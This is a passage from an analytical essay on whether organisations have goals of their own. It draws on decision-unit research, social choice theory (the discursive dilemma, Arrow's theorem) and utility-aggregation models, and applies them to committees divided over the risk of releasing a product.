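Gilbert also argued that a group can hold a view its members do not. A poetry discussion group may settle on an interpretation of a poem because nobody objects strongly enough to prolong the argument, and members may then say what "we" think while privately disagreeing. On Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to upholding it as a body.

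Jennifer Lackey replied in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) with the example of a tobacco company. The directors all know that smoking is addictive and causes disease, but because of the money at stake they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is safe. If joint commitment were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so could not be lying. Lackey thinks it is obviously lying, and concludes that a group's belief must depend on what its members really believe.

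For a group to hold a belief, on Lackey's account, a significant share of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) must hold it, and their grounds for it must make sense together. Suppose half of a board expects a boiler to explode because a valve is too tight, and the other half because the same valve is too loose. A simple count would show complete agreement about the danger, but the board would have no coherent reason for believing in it and no agreed way to remove it.

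Gilbert's committees are a problem for modal analysis if the aim is to learn an organisation's official position, but less of one if the aim is to forecast. If the Library Committee had to vote on starch, its members' private beliefs would be an excellent guide to the result. Lackey's tobacco company is a reason to prefer confidential answers to public statements, as the Institute for Security and Technology did when it promised to publish only anonymous results. Lackey's restriction to operative members also raises the question of who has authority, which counting members' views leaves out.

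### Motives inferred from leaders' perceptions

Some political scientists try to infer what a state wants from how its leaders see the world. *Foreign Policy Motivation* (Cottam, 1977) treats a state's motivation as a mixture of the fears and aspirations of publics, interest groups, sets of bureaucrats and important individuals. The analyst identifies and weighs these motives, and Cottam applied this method to the British in Egypt. The weighing matters most when important people disagree. An official who fears losing a canal and a minister who hopes to gain a colony may support the same occupation, and whether "the British motive" is fear or ambition will depend on which of them has more weight.

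In his Cold War study *Perceptions and Behavior in Soviet Foreign Policy*, Richard Herrmann (1985) used a narrower group, the members of the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee). He compared the main American theories about Soviet motives with Soviet conduct in Central Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia and the arms race, then weighed his conclusions against the themes of Politburo members' speeches and publications. Using both conduct and statements is sensible, because neither is reliable alone.

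An analyst who studies a committee's speeches finds a set of perceptions for each speaker. To describe "the Soviet view", the analyst can either take the most common theme, which is modal analysis of a very small elite, or give most weight to the members who could decide policy. Both methods give the same result when the leaders agree. But if the general secretary saw the United States as a declining power and most of his colleagues saw it as a growing threat, the two methods would produce opposite accounts of Soviet motives from the same speeches.

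Herrmann later developed a theory of the images that leaders have of other countries. Scholars of the Cold War had concentrated on the image of the enemy, and Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995), in *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*, added four more: the ally, the imperialist, the colony and the degenerate. In this theory, each image leads to a different kind of strategy. For example, a leader who thinks a neighbour is a degenerate, with plenty of weapons but little will to use them, sees a chance to expand, while one who thinks it is an imperialist sees a stronger power to resist.

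The theory helps separate motives because either image can lead to the same conduct, such as a large purchase of weapons. But it doesn't remove the problem of disagreement, because the fears and aspirations in Cottam's work, the perceptions in Herrmann's, and the images in Herrmann and Fischerkeller's are all states of somebody's mind. Herrmann and Fischerkeller applied the theory to relations across the Persian Gulf from 1977 to 1990, a period in which revolutionaries replaced the Shah of Iran. Anyone who writes about "Iran's image of Iraq" in those years needs to say whose image it was.

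### Finding the decision unit

*Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (Hermann and Hermann, 1989) gives an explicit procedure for deciding whose view to study. The analyst looks for the "ultimate decision unit", the person, group or set of groups that can commit or withhold a government's resources and whose decision others in the government cannot reverse without serious consequences.

The unit takes one of three forms. A predominant leader can make the choice alone and stifle opposition. Hermann and Hermann illustrate this with Abraham Lincoln's reputed remark to his cabinet that the vote was eleven to one and the one had won. In a single group, such as a cabinet or a politburo, the members decide together, though they don't all have to agree or have equal influence. Multiple autonomous actors are people or bodies that must cooperate because none of them can commit the government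 alone. Parties in a coalition government are often in this position, since any of them can bring the government down by leaving.

The form can change from one issue to the next within the same country. An American president may commit the government alone with an answer at a press conference, but needs the Senate's agreement for a treaty. To identify the unit for a particular problem, Hermann and Hermann ask fourteen questions in order:

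1. What problem does the government face?
2. Does one leader have the power to commit or withhold resources on this issue, whatever others think?
3. Has that leader taken an active interest in foreign and defence policy in the past?
4. Do the country's leaders see the problem as critical, or does it call for high-level diplomacy or protocol?
5. Does the problem concern something in which the leader has a personal interest?
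6. Does the leader stay involved after setting the general direction?
7. Does the leader bring in selected others throughout and give them a veto?
8. Does a single policy group dominate this kind of issue?
9. Does one group have final authority over critical problems?
10. Is this problem critical?
11. Do the groups involved form a hierarchy in which one of them can make an authoritative decision?
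12. Do all the people whose support is essential belong to the same group, so that outsiders cannot easily change its decision?
13. Does the government depend on the approval of an outside power for this kind of issue?
14. Are there two or more separate actors, none of which can commit the government's resources alone?

Questions 2 to 7 determine whether a predominant leader is in charge. The leader must both have the power to decide and use it, because a leader may take no interest in the problem or may hand it to someone else. If no leader meets both conditions, the analyst looks for a single group, and if there isn't one either, concludes that the unit consists of autonomous actors. The answer to the question about outside powers can change the result. Hermann and Hermann classify the president of the Philippines in the 1960s as a predominant leader on relations with South-East Asia, but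 as sharing authority with the Americans on the economy and on the country's position between East and West.

A formal right to approve a decision does not by itself make someone part of the decision unit. If a higher body approves a lower body's recommendation without reviewing it thoroughly or considering alternatives, Hermann and Hermann count the lower body as the decision-maker. By the same reasoning, a company's board would not be the decision unit if it approved every product the chief executive brought to it.

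An analyst who has found the unit may still not know whose perception of risk to attribute to the organisation. Hermann and Hermann distinguish self-contained units from those open to outside influence. A leader who ignores unwelcome information is self-contained, so the analyst mainly needs to know that leader's beliefs. A leader who is sensitive to other opinions may act on someone else's estimate. A single group is self-contained if its members can agree quickly; otherwise it is open to outside influence.

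Autonomous actors are the hardest case. If they accept one another's right to share power, they can bargain, and the result may be a compromise between several estimates of the danger. If each denies the others' legitimacy, they will probably deadlock, and the government will do nothing. This does not show that anyone thought inaction was safest, and there may be no prevailing view to attribute to the government.

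### What the decision unit predicts

Hermann and Hermann tested their scheme on 5,185 foreign policy actions recorded for 25 countries between 1959 and 1968. They matched the decision units to these actions and measured how hostile each action was, how strongly it committed the government, and whether the government used diplomacy or other instruments, such as economic and military power. They expected self-contained units to act more extremely because such units pay less attention to complications and other people's objections.

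Hermann and Hermann expected single groups to be the most extreme because psychologists had found that discussion tends to push a group's members further in the direction most of them already favoured. The results for hostility fitted their predictions. On a scale from 1 (friendly) to 3 (hostile), single groups averaged 2.04, predominant leaders 1.84 and autonomous actors 1.70. Self-contained units were also more hostile than units open to influence.

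The other results were mixed. Self-contained leaders and groups tended towards very strong or very weak commitments, as predicted, but autonomous actors showed the opposite pattern, which Hermann and Hermann attribute to deadlock. On a four-point scale of commitment, actors in a hostile relationship averaged 2.09, and those who could bargain averaged 2.40. Single groups that could agree quickly relied more on diplomacy than divided groups did, although Hermann and Hermann had predicted that the single groups would use more economic and military instruments.

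These effects are small. Judging by the published analyses of variance, the type and condition of the decision unit together account for roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in each kind of behaviour. The 5,185 actions also came from only a few dozen leaders and groups, so they are not independent, and the significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

Hermann and Hermann showed that the form of the decision unit has some connection with how a government behaves, but they did not record what each leader or group believed about a particular danger and check whether the government acted on it. Their procedure is a good way to decide whose beliefs to investigate, but a supporter of the prevailing view needs evidence from elsewhere that those beliefs explain the decision.

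### Groups behind the government

Another approach is to look for a state's goals outside the government. Moravcsik (2022), in *Liberal Theories of International Relations*, argues that every state represents some subset of its society, and that the state's preferences are those of the groups it represents, weighted by their power at home. This subset may range from a single tyrant, such as Pol Pot, to a large part of the public. Moravcsik uses "liberal" to mean theories that explain foreign policy by what social groups want, not left-wing politics.

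A simple version of this idea multiplies the value each group places on an outcome by the group's share of power, then adds up the results. Suppose consumers value free trade at 4 and uncompetitive producers value it at −3. If the groups have equal power, the state values free trade at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and favours it. If the producers have 60 per cent of the power, the total is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, and the state prefers protection. Moravcsik cites American trade policy before 1934 as a case in which political institutions gave protectionist interests disproportionate power.

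This approach explains why a government's goals can survive a change of leader if the same groups remain powerful, and why they can change completely when new groups take over. Moravcsik's example is Germany, which pursued militant nationalism under Hitler but later, as a capitalist democracy, wanted exports and peaceful reunification.

Moravcsik's theory is less useful when people disagree only about how large a risk is. It separates what states want from beliefs about which means will achieve it, and leaves those beliefs to other theories. Willingness to take risks is a matter of preference, but two groups that differ only about the odds have the same preferences in Moravcsik's sense. Knowing how powerful each group is might suggest whose estimate the government will accept, but officials may have their own sources of information and trust neither group's estimate.

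Krasner's cases are also hard for Moravcsik to explain, because American officials sometimes refused what powerful companies wanted. Moravcsik could reply that the officials represented other, more powerful groups. That might be right, but showing it would require a measure of those groups' power that doesn't depend on their having got their way.

The decision-unit method can include the influence of social groups without attributing every decision to them. Kaarbo, writing about the study of foreign policy, describes the central decision-making unit and its leaders' understandings as funnels for other domestic and international factors. An industry that wants protection, for example, has to persuade or pressure someone who can commit the government. That person's beliefs about the demand may then matter as much as the industry's power.

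### The problem of hindsight

The most obvious objection to using the prevailing view is that an analyst may learn whose view prevailed only by seeing what the organisation did. If a company stops a project, the analyst finds someone who wanted to stop it and says that this person's view prevailed. If the company goes ahead, the analyst picks someone else. When each option has at least one supporter on a committee, the analyst can always find such a person, so this method doesn't explain the committee's decision.

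Hermann and Hermann's procedure largely avoids this mistake. They asked country specialists about the structure of the government, the issues it faced and the relationships between the people and groups involved, and worked out the decision unit from the answers. They did not ask who had made each decision, a question they considered often unanswerable. They then matched units to actions by subject. For instance, a group with authority over foreign economic policy counted as the decision unit for all of that country's economic actions, friendly or hostile. Some of the predictions failed, which would have been unlikely if they had chosen the units to fit the outcomes.

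Some hindsight remains, because the specialists already knew the history of the period. They may have judged a minister powerful because the minister's side had won important arguments. Each country also had only one specialist, so nobody could check whether another expert would have given the same answers.

Using past victories to identify a powerful person is not circular as long as the analyst uses them to explain later decisions. If a finance director won nine of the last ten disputes about risk, the analyst can reasonably predict that she will win the next one. That prediction can fail, and if it does, the analyst was wrong about who had authority or about what the director believed. Using her victory in a dispute to explain the outcome of that same dispute would be circular.

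A strict test would require the analyst to name the decision unit, record that unit's estimate of the risk and predict the choice before the organisation makes it. With three equally likely options each time, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 243 chance of predicting five decisions in a row. An analyst who waits until after each decision to say whose view prevailed can get all five right without knowing anything about the organisation.

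### Present decisions and future leaders

The prevailing view is the better guide to what an organisation is doing now. In an AI strategy published in January 2026, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. Alignment here means how well an AI system's aims match those its makers intended. Only 29 per cent of the practitioners in the survey favoured speed over safety at least mildly. Their answers would not help an analyst explain the strategy, which would require knowing which officials decided its contents and what those officials believed about the risks.

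The modal view becomes more useful when those officials leave, because their successors may well come from the same community of practitioners. If a new leader were chosen at random from a group in which 38 per cent held the modal view, that view would have a 38 per cent chance of becoming the prevailing one. It would be the best single guess, but probably still wrong. The forecast improves when a majority holds the view and the new decision unit has several members. If 60 per cent of the group hold a view, there is a 60 per cent chance that a random successor will share it, and about a 73 per cent chance that a majority of a random nine-member committee will.

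Successors are not chosen at random. Leaders tend to promote people who agree with them, which can keep an unpopular view in charge for years. Voters or shareholders may also choose a new leader because they want a change. A modal analyst can allow for this by surveying the likely candidates separately and finding out who will choose between them.

The prevailing view can change much faster than the most common one. Hermann and Hermann classify Nikita Khrushchev as the Soviet Union's predominant leader until his colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the Politburo as the decision unit from then on. Few Soviet officials can have changed their minds that month about the dangers of nuclear war or the intentions of the United States. But an analyst who had inferred Soviet goals only from Khrushchev's perceptions would have had to start again, while one who had also studied the rest of the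 Politburo would already have known something about the people now in charge.

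## Goals set by decision rules, and the case that only people have goals

The modal view and the prevailing view are both held by people, so an analyst who has found one of them still has to explain why it counts as the organisation's goal and not just theirs. Sceptics think no explanation will work. Cyert and March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not".

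Their reason was partly practical. Conflict inside organisations often stays unresolved, and they thought a theory that required consistent goals would explain real decisions poorly. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces much of the modern economics of firms' internal workings to this idea.

If a firm has no goal of its own, something else has to explain why it acts in one direction. Cyert and March proposed that a firm is a coalition whose members join in return for benefits such as money, authority and good treatment. Many of these benefits are promises about policy. Gibbons describes a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise gives the school a direction, although the dean may have cared only about getting the votes.

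A company's policy on risk could have the same origin. Suppose a cautious director will support an expansion only if every product is tested for six months, and the other directors agree because they want to expand. Someone who says "the company wants safety" is then describing one director, since the others see the testing as a drawback. The sceptic can also predict that the others will have no reason of their own to keep the policy if the cautious director leaves, which nobody could tell from that description alone.

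### Policy that nobody chose

Allison raised similar doubts about states with two rival models of government, one based on organisations' routines and the other on bargaining between officials. In the bargaining model, which he called bureaucratic politics, the outcome is a "resultant", a term from physics. For example, two people who pull a boat from opposite banks of a canal move it straight ahead, although neither pulls in that direction.

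Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison's bargaining model, among other faults, does not clearly separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. This distinction matters a great deal for an organisation divided over risk. They cite an earlier suggestion by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden that people bargain when they want different things, but try to persuade one another when they want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. People have little reason to make concessions if evidence might win the argument for them.

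The seven committee members disagree only about the chance of an accident, so on this view they should argue about test results before they start trading favours. The argument could still be bitter. Bendor and Hammond point out that people who share a goal may quarrel fiercely if the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain, and an outsider could easily mistake the quarrel for a conflict over goals.

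Bendor and Hammond also ask why a president would bargain with officials whom he appointed and can dismiss. The officials may have allies elsewhere, such as in Congress, or they may know more than the president does. But their extra knowledge is most useful if the president is unaware of it, and an official who opened negotiations would reveal it. Bendor and Hammond see little sign of bargaining even in the Cuban missile crisis, Allison's own case. The bargaining model seems to suit legislatures and coalition governments better than a hierarchy with an attentive chief.

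### Congress as a "they"

Legislatures are therefore the sceptics' best case. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, separates two arguments in Shepsle's article, one of which concerns majority cycles. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the order of voting can determine which proposal wins, and nobody can distinguish the will of the majority from the agenda-setter's manoeuvres.

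The other argument would hold even if cycles never occurred. Legislators may vote for the same bill for different or even conflicting reasons, and so disagree about what it is for. In Doerfler's illustration, one legislator supports a policy because she expects it to work, while another expects it to fail but wants to look as if he is doing something. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds similar doubts about a legislature's intentions among legal realists, pragmatists and textualists, who disagree about much else.

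Legislators may also make a law incoherent on purpose. In *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994) imagine a majority made up of two factions. One insists on protecting the nation's air without qualification. The other wants to allow some deterioration, for example in places where the air is very clean. Each would rather have no law than one that contained only the other's approach. That leaves them to compromise, say nothing on the matter, or put both approaches into the law under separate titles.

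Jorgensen and Shepsle compare the last choice to taking a lottery ticket instead of its cash value, because a court will eventually have to decide which title wins. The factions can agree to such a lottery more easily when they hold different beliefs about the odds. Suppose each faction values winning in court at 1, losing at 0 and a compromise at 0.5. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both will choose the lottery, although they cannot both be right. Jorgensen and Shepsle conclude that no single decision-maker could be incoherent in this way, and that courts should therefore not imagine one behind the statute.

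They add that legislators usually vote on a whole package, so an observer can learn little from the vote about how many of them supported each part. Company boards do the same when they approve an annual plan. A board may accept a plan with a large safety budget and an early launch date even though neither has majority support among its members.

### Rules that make a decision the company's own

The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known reply in 1979, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is a chart of posts and levels that shows who may decide what. The second is a set of rules, usually in company policy, for recognising a decision as the corporation's and not merely that of the people who made it.

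French imagined three Gulf Oil Corporation executives deciding whether the corporation should join a uranium cartel. They read reports passed up through the company's departments and then vote. Because the corporation's structure authorises them to vote on this matter, their vote is also the corporation's decision. If joining the cartel carries out an established policy, the corporation has joined for that reason, even if one executive voted for it to please a friend. Shepsle's point about mixed motives is somewhat weaker here, because the rules determine which reasons count as the corporation's.

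Doerfler supports part of this reply with an argument about delegation. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to let the company's chief lawyer control legal strategy. Nobody has to add up the members' attitudes to the settlement. Members of Congress have not similarly agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative, and they have no method of reconciling the aims of the people who drafted a bill with those of the people who amended it. Doerfler concludes that Congress intends hardly anything beyond enacting the text.

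This explains why the sceptics' case is stronger for some organisations than for others. If a company's members have agreed to leave judgements about accidents to a safety officer, the officer's estimate is the company's estimate, even if most of the staff think it is wrong. Without such an agreement, the members may all hold different estimates, and the company has no estimate of its own.

The philosopher John Danley objected that French's structure does not match how corporations make decisions. The safety officer may formally have the final say while two founders settle the matter over lunch. French could answer that the true rule is then that the founders decide. But an analyst who can identify that rule only by seeing who wins faces the problem of hindsight again.

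### Three members and a consistent group

Christian List and Philip Pettit, also philosophers, argue that a group that tries to be consistent cannot simply copy its members' views. Suppose three people must judge whether a product's tests are sound, whether its safeguards are sound, and whether to release it. All three agree that they should release it only if both are sound.

| | Tests are sound | Safeguards are sound | Release |
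|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members accept that the tests are sound, two accept that the safeguards are sound, but two reject the release that follows from those judgements. The majority view is therefore inconsistent, even though each member's own view is consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

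The group can answer all three questions consistently only if it adopts at least one view that most of its members reject. If it votes only on the tests and the safeguards and draws the conclusion from those votes, it releases the product against the wishes of two members. It can instead vote only on the release and refuse, but then it has to reject either the tests or the safeguards, each of which two members consider sound. Letting one member decide everything leads to the same problem, because every member disagrees with the majority about something.

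In 2002 List and Pettit proved a general version, related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective rankings. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, gives every member the same influence, and settles each question by the same method, using only the members' answers to that question.

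Pettit stresses that the problem often builds up over time. The three members might tell a customer in March that the tests are sound and in June that the safeguards are sound. When they vote on the release in September, they must either go back on something they told the customer or release a product that most of them don't want to release. If they regularly stick to their earlier judgements, someone who knows the group's record will predict its decisions better than someone who polls the members.

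The dilemma is fairly rare in small groups. If each of three members independently accepts each premise with a probability of two-thirds, it arises about 13 per cent of the time, and less often at any other shared probability. It can be almost certain in a large group. If 60 per cent of the members accept each premise, independently of whether they accept the other, only 36 per cent accept both. The surveyed security practitioners' preferences about the autonomy and purpose of AI systems showed a similar pattern.

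A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the group has a mind. Somebody chose to have the members vote on the premises, and a different choice would have produced a different "view of the group". The members may also vote insincerely. The second member, who opposes release, can prevent it by pretending to doubt the tests. The group would then officially hold, by two votes to one, that the tests are unsound, although only the third member believes it.

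Cyert and March expected such behaviour. They wrote that people in organisations try to influence decisions by biasing the information they pass on, and that the recipients learn to allow for the bias. If all three members know that the second exaggerates, they may reach sensible decisions while keeping an inaccurate record of what they believe. The record would then be a poor guide to the group's next decision.

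### From members' utilities to the organisation's

Csaszar and Eklund build on the idea that rules create goals. They calculate what an organisation's preferences would be under a given rule. Their aim is to describe what that rule does, not to find an ideal way to combine opinions, which Arrow's theorem frustrates.

Their method has three steps. The first turns each member's utility into a probability of approval. A member sees a project's value imperfectly, so Csaszar and Eklund add a random error to the member's utility, u, and assume that the member approves if the total is above zero. With the usual choice of error (the logistic distribution), the probability of approval is

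s = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A member with a utility of 0 approves half the time. At a utility of 2 the figure is 88 per cent, and at −2 it is 12 per cent.

The second step combines the members' approval probabilities using the organisation's rule. If two members, A and B, must both approve, the organisation approves with probability s_A × s_B. If either can approve alone, a rule that economists call polyarchy, the probability is 1 − (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B). Two members who each approve half the time approve a quarter of projects under the first rule and three-quarters under the second.

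The third step treats the organisation as if it were one person and works out what utility would make that person approve with the same probability. This reverses the first step, so u = log(s / (1 − s)). Under unanimity the algebra is short. For a single person, 1/s equals 1 + e^(−u). For the pair, 1/s equals (1 + e^(−u_A))(1 + e^(−u_B)). Setting the two equal and multiplying out the brackets gives

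e^(−u) = e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−(u_A + u_B)).

The largest of the three terms on the right is usually much larger than the other two, so the organisation's utility is close to the lowest of u_A, u_B and their sum. The error in this approximation is never more than about 1.1. When either member can approve alone, the organisation's utility is close to the highest of the same three numbers.

In Csaszar and Eklund's main example, one member has a utility of 5 + x and another has a utility of −5 + 3x, where x is the project's outcome. They consider a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 10.

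| | 5 + x | −5 + 3x | Sum | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Lose 10 | −5 | −35 | −40 | −40 | −5 |
| Average | 5 | −5 | 0 | −12.5 | 17.5 |

Under unanimity, the organisation's utility for the bet is −12.5, the same as for a certain loss of 2.5. Under the other rule, it is 17.5, the same as for a certain gain of 4.4. Each member alone would value the bet the same as a certain outcome of zero, so both are risk-neutral.

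Csaszar and Eklund calculate that the unanimous organisation needs a 73 per cent chance of winning before it will accept the bet, while the other needs only 11 per cent. The first member alone would need 25 per cent and the second 58 per cent. The same two people thus seem to form an organisation that is more cautious or bolder than either of them, depending on the rule.

A decision rule can also make an organisation appear to have a preference that none of its members has. Csaszar and Eklund describe an academic department in which one faction likes theoreticians, the other likes empiricists, and both must approve every appointment. The department behaves as if it preferred candidates in the middle, although neither faction does, and an outsider might describe this as a commitment to balance. In their example, the department approves even the most acceptable candidate only about 20 per cent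 of the time.

### Voting on a bet as a whole

Csaszar and Eklund get the figures of 2.5 and 4.4 by working out the organisation's utility for winning and for losing separately, then averaging the two. Members of a real committee would probably vote on the bet itself, so each would average the two outcomes before the rule combined their votes. The first member values the bet at 5 and the second at −5, the same values they give a certain outcome of zero. Under either rule, the committee would therefore be as likely to approve the bet as to approve a certain zero.

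If the chance of winning rises to 65 per cent, the members value the bet at 8 and 4, so a unanimous vote in favour is almost certain. But the recovered utility function gives 0.65 × 15 − 0.35 × 40, or −4.25, so a single person with that function would turn down a bet that both members want. The function is accurate for projects with a known outcome but misleading for gambles, which are the decisions that divide people over risk.

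Despite this objection, the more general claim that the same people can form a cautious or a bold organisation still holds. With even odds, the committee approves the bet less than 1 per cent of the time if both members must agree, and more than 99 per cent of the time if either can approve alone. But the organisation is cautious or bold because the rule lets one member's standard decide the outcome, not because the organisation has acquired an attitude to risk that neither member has.

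In a yes-or-no vote on immediate release by the seven-member committee, a rule of this kind would determine whose belief about the risk decides the outcome. If approval must be unanimous, any member who expects the release to do more harm than good can block it, including the member who puts the chance of an accident at 0.40. If one member's approval is enough, the three who put the chance at 0.02 decide.

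Csaszar and Eklund's utilities do not separate beliefs from values. Csaszar and Eklund compare a member with a high baseline to an optimist, so the difference between 5 and −5 could reflect what the members want or what they expect. The identification problem remains even if the recovered function forecasts approvals well.

### Shared mistakes, hard bargaining and unwritten rules

The method also assumes that members make mistakes independently. Csaszar and Eklund say this assumption is easy to relax, but relaxing it can change the results greatly. Suppose each of ten members has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous product. If their errors are independent and any one of them can approve, the organisation approves the product 65 per cent of the time. If all ten must agree, it does so once in ten billion times. But if they all rely on the same test report, and so make the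 same mistake together, the organisation approves the product 10 per cent of the time under either rule.

Organisations sometimes create independence deliberately. Bendor and Hammond recount that the US Navy had several teams work separately on a key component of the Polaris missile, to improve the odds that at least one would finish on time. If each of three teams had an even chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5 per cent. A committee whose members read the same briefing lacks this independence, and requiring unanimity may give it false confidence.

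Sincerity matters here as much as in the discursive dilemma. A member with a veto can refuse a project he likes in order to extract a concession on something else. As in Cyert and March's coalition, his probability of approval then depends on what the others are prepared to offer, and the recovered utility function will partly measure the concessions he requires in order to agree.

Finally, the analyst has to know the decision rule. An organisation that approves a quarter of borderline projects might consist of two open-minded people who must both agree, or of one sceptical chief with a utility of about −1.1. The third step of the method gives the same function for both, but they would respond differently to a change of staff. Replacing one of the pair with an enthusiast who approved everything would raise approvals to a half, while adding that enthusiast to the chief's staff might change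 nothing.

Csaszar and Eklund suggest testing their predictions in a laboratory by measuring the utilities of a group's members and checking whether the group behaves as predicted. They also suggest treating an AI system as another member, either as a gatekeeper whose approval every project needs or as a spotter that can approve a project by itself. The choice of role would change how much risk a company takes, even if its staff and its AI system stayed the same.

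### An agency that chooses in a circle

Some organisations have no utility function for the third step to recover. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, studies a simple agency in which a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can replace it, though doing so takes time and effort. The boss and the subordinate each have consistent preferences.

To put numbers on Jo's example, suppose the agency must decide how long to test a product. The boss values one month of testing at 0, six months at 1 and twelve months at 2. The subordinate has the opposite preferences, and overruling a decision lowers the boss's payoff by 1.5.

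If the choice is between one month and six, the subordinate picks one month. The boss would gain only 1 by changing the decision, which is less than the cost, so it stands. Between six months and twelve, the subordinate picks six, and the boss again leaves the decision alone. But if the choice is between one month and twelve, the boss overrules the subordinate, because the gain of 2 exceeds the cost. The agency therefore chooses one month over six, six months over twelve, and twelve months over one.

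No utility function can describe these choices, since it would have to rate one month above six, six above twelve and twelve above one. Csaszar and Eklund's method scores each project independently of the alternatives, but whether this agency accepts one month of testing depends on what else is available.

The agency would also fail Krasner's test of consistency, although nobody in it is confused and no majority vote has produced a cycle. Yet an observer who knows both people's preferences and what the boss would lose by overruling the subordinate can predict every decision. If all three options are available, the subordinate will choose six months, which is neither person's first choice, because the boss would replace one month with twelve. This is close to an ideal case for Cyert and March, since individual aims explain everything and attributing an aim to the agency would only mislead.

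In Jo's model, an analyst can also learn only so much from the person at the top. If overruling is difficult, a new boss with different views may change nothing, because the subordinate's decision will still stand. The boss's preferences alone determine the policy when the boss can overrule freely, and the circle then disappears. An agency can therefore become easier to treat as a single actor because its head can intervene more easily, even if what its staff want hasn't changed.

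### Whether anyone answers for the goal

A utility function can summarise what an organisation does without being a goal that anyone has to defend. Csaszar and Eklund say only that one can analyse a firm *as if* it were a unitary actor. Doerfler recommends a similar attitude to legislative intent, which he compares to a children's game of cops and robbers. Within the game, whether it is true that Mary has a gun depends on whether she is holding a twig. Attributing an intention to Congress is a similar pretence, in which the truth of the attribution depends on the text of the statute.

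Pretending that an organisation has goals may be good enough for forecasting, but blaming it requires more. French believed that corporations could be morally responsible for what they do. Axeman, in a dissertation on French's view, asks whether people who condemn a corporation really hold it morally responsible, or whether they want it to pay compensation or are condemning the people who made the decision. Salviato argues in a doctoral thesis that corporations lack the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, and divides responsibility between individuals who take part directly in wrongdoing and those who are responsible because of their place in the corporate structure. Courts hold companies liable under legal rules, which do not settle whether companies can be morally responsible.

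One way to tell a goal from a mere summary is to see what happens when something gets in its way. Suppose a company refuses most dangerous products only because ten people must approve each one. If the engineers find a way to ship products without a vote, the company's caution will disappear, and nobody has the job of restoring it. Now suppose the company has a standing policy of avoiding accidents and a safety officer with the authority to enforce it. The officer will try to close the loophole, and so should the officer's successor.

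*Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* makes a comparable argument about legislatures. Later lawmakers learn how a statute works in practice and have many chances to change or abolish it. If they keep it, the essay suggests, one can plausibly think of the legislature as still pursuing more or less the same aim, although its members have changed. The argument is more convincing when lawmakers have reviewed the statute than when they have never got round to repealing it.

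Cyert and March could reply that the safety officer is a person too, whose aim is to do the job well. In some companies, that aim may fully explain what the officer does. But suppose a series of officers disagree about how dangerous the company's products are, and those who privately think the danger is exaggerated close loopholes as diligently as those who fear a disaster. The company's policy and the authority it grants would then explain the officers' conduct better than their own perceptions of risk. If only the officers who fear a disaster close loopholes, those who say that only people have goals are right about that company.

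## Whether people who disagree about risk can share one stable ranking

An organisation passes an aggregation test only if its members' views combine into a ranking that is consistent and, as Krasner insisted, lasting. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when people who disagree about risk can produce such a ranking. It depends mainly on how many risks they disagree about and whether they also want different things.

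### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's rankings of several options into one collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings happened to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might reasonably have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
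- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

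Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second because it can produce a cycle.

Majority voting will give a company a stable ranking if its members' views are similar enough. An aggregation test applied to a particular company needs only a ranking that fits the views its members have, whereas Arrow wanted a procedure that would work for any views they might have. A sceptic would therefore need more than Arrow's theorem to show that such a company's will is an illusion, as some political theorists, following William Riker, conclude about "the will of the people".

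Giving up any one of the conditions also makes a collective ranking possible. A company that followed its founder's written priorities, whatever its members thought, would violate only the Pareto condition. A committee that always adopted its chief's ranking would violate only the ban on dictators. The chief of the seven-member committee ranks stop first, delay second and release third, which is a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem therefore does not prevent a strict hierarchy from having a ranking, although supporters of an aggregation test may object that adopting one person's ranking does not combine the members' rankings.

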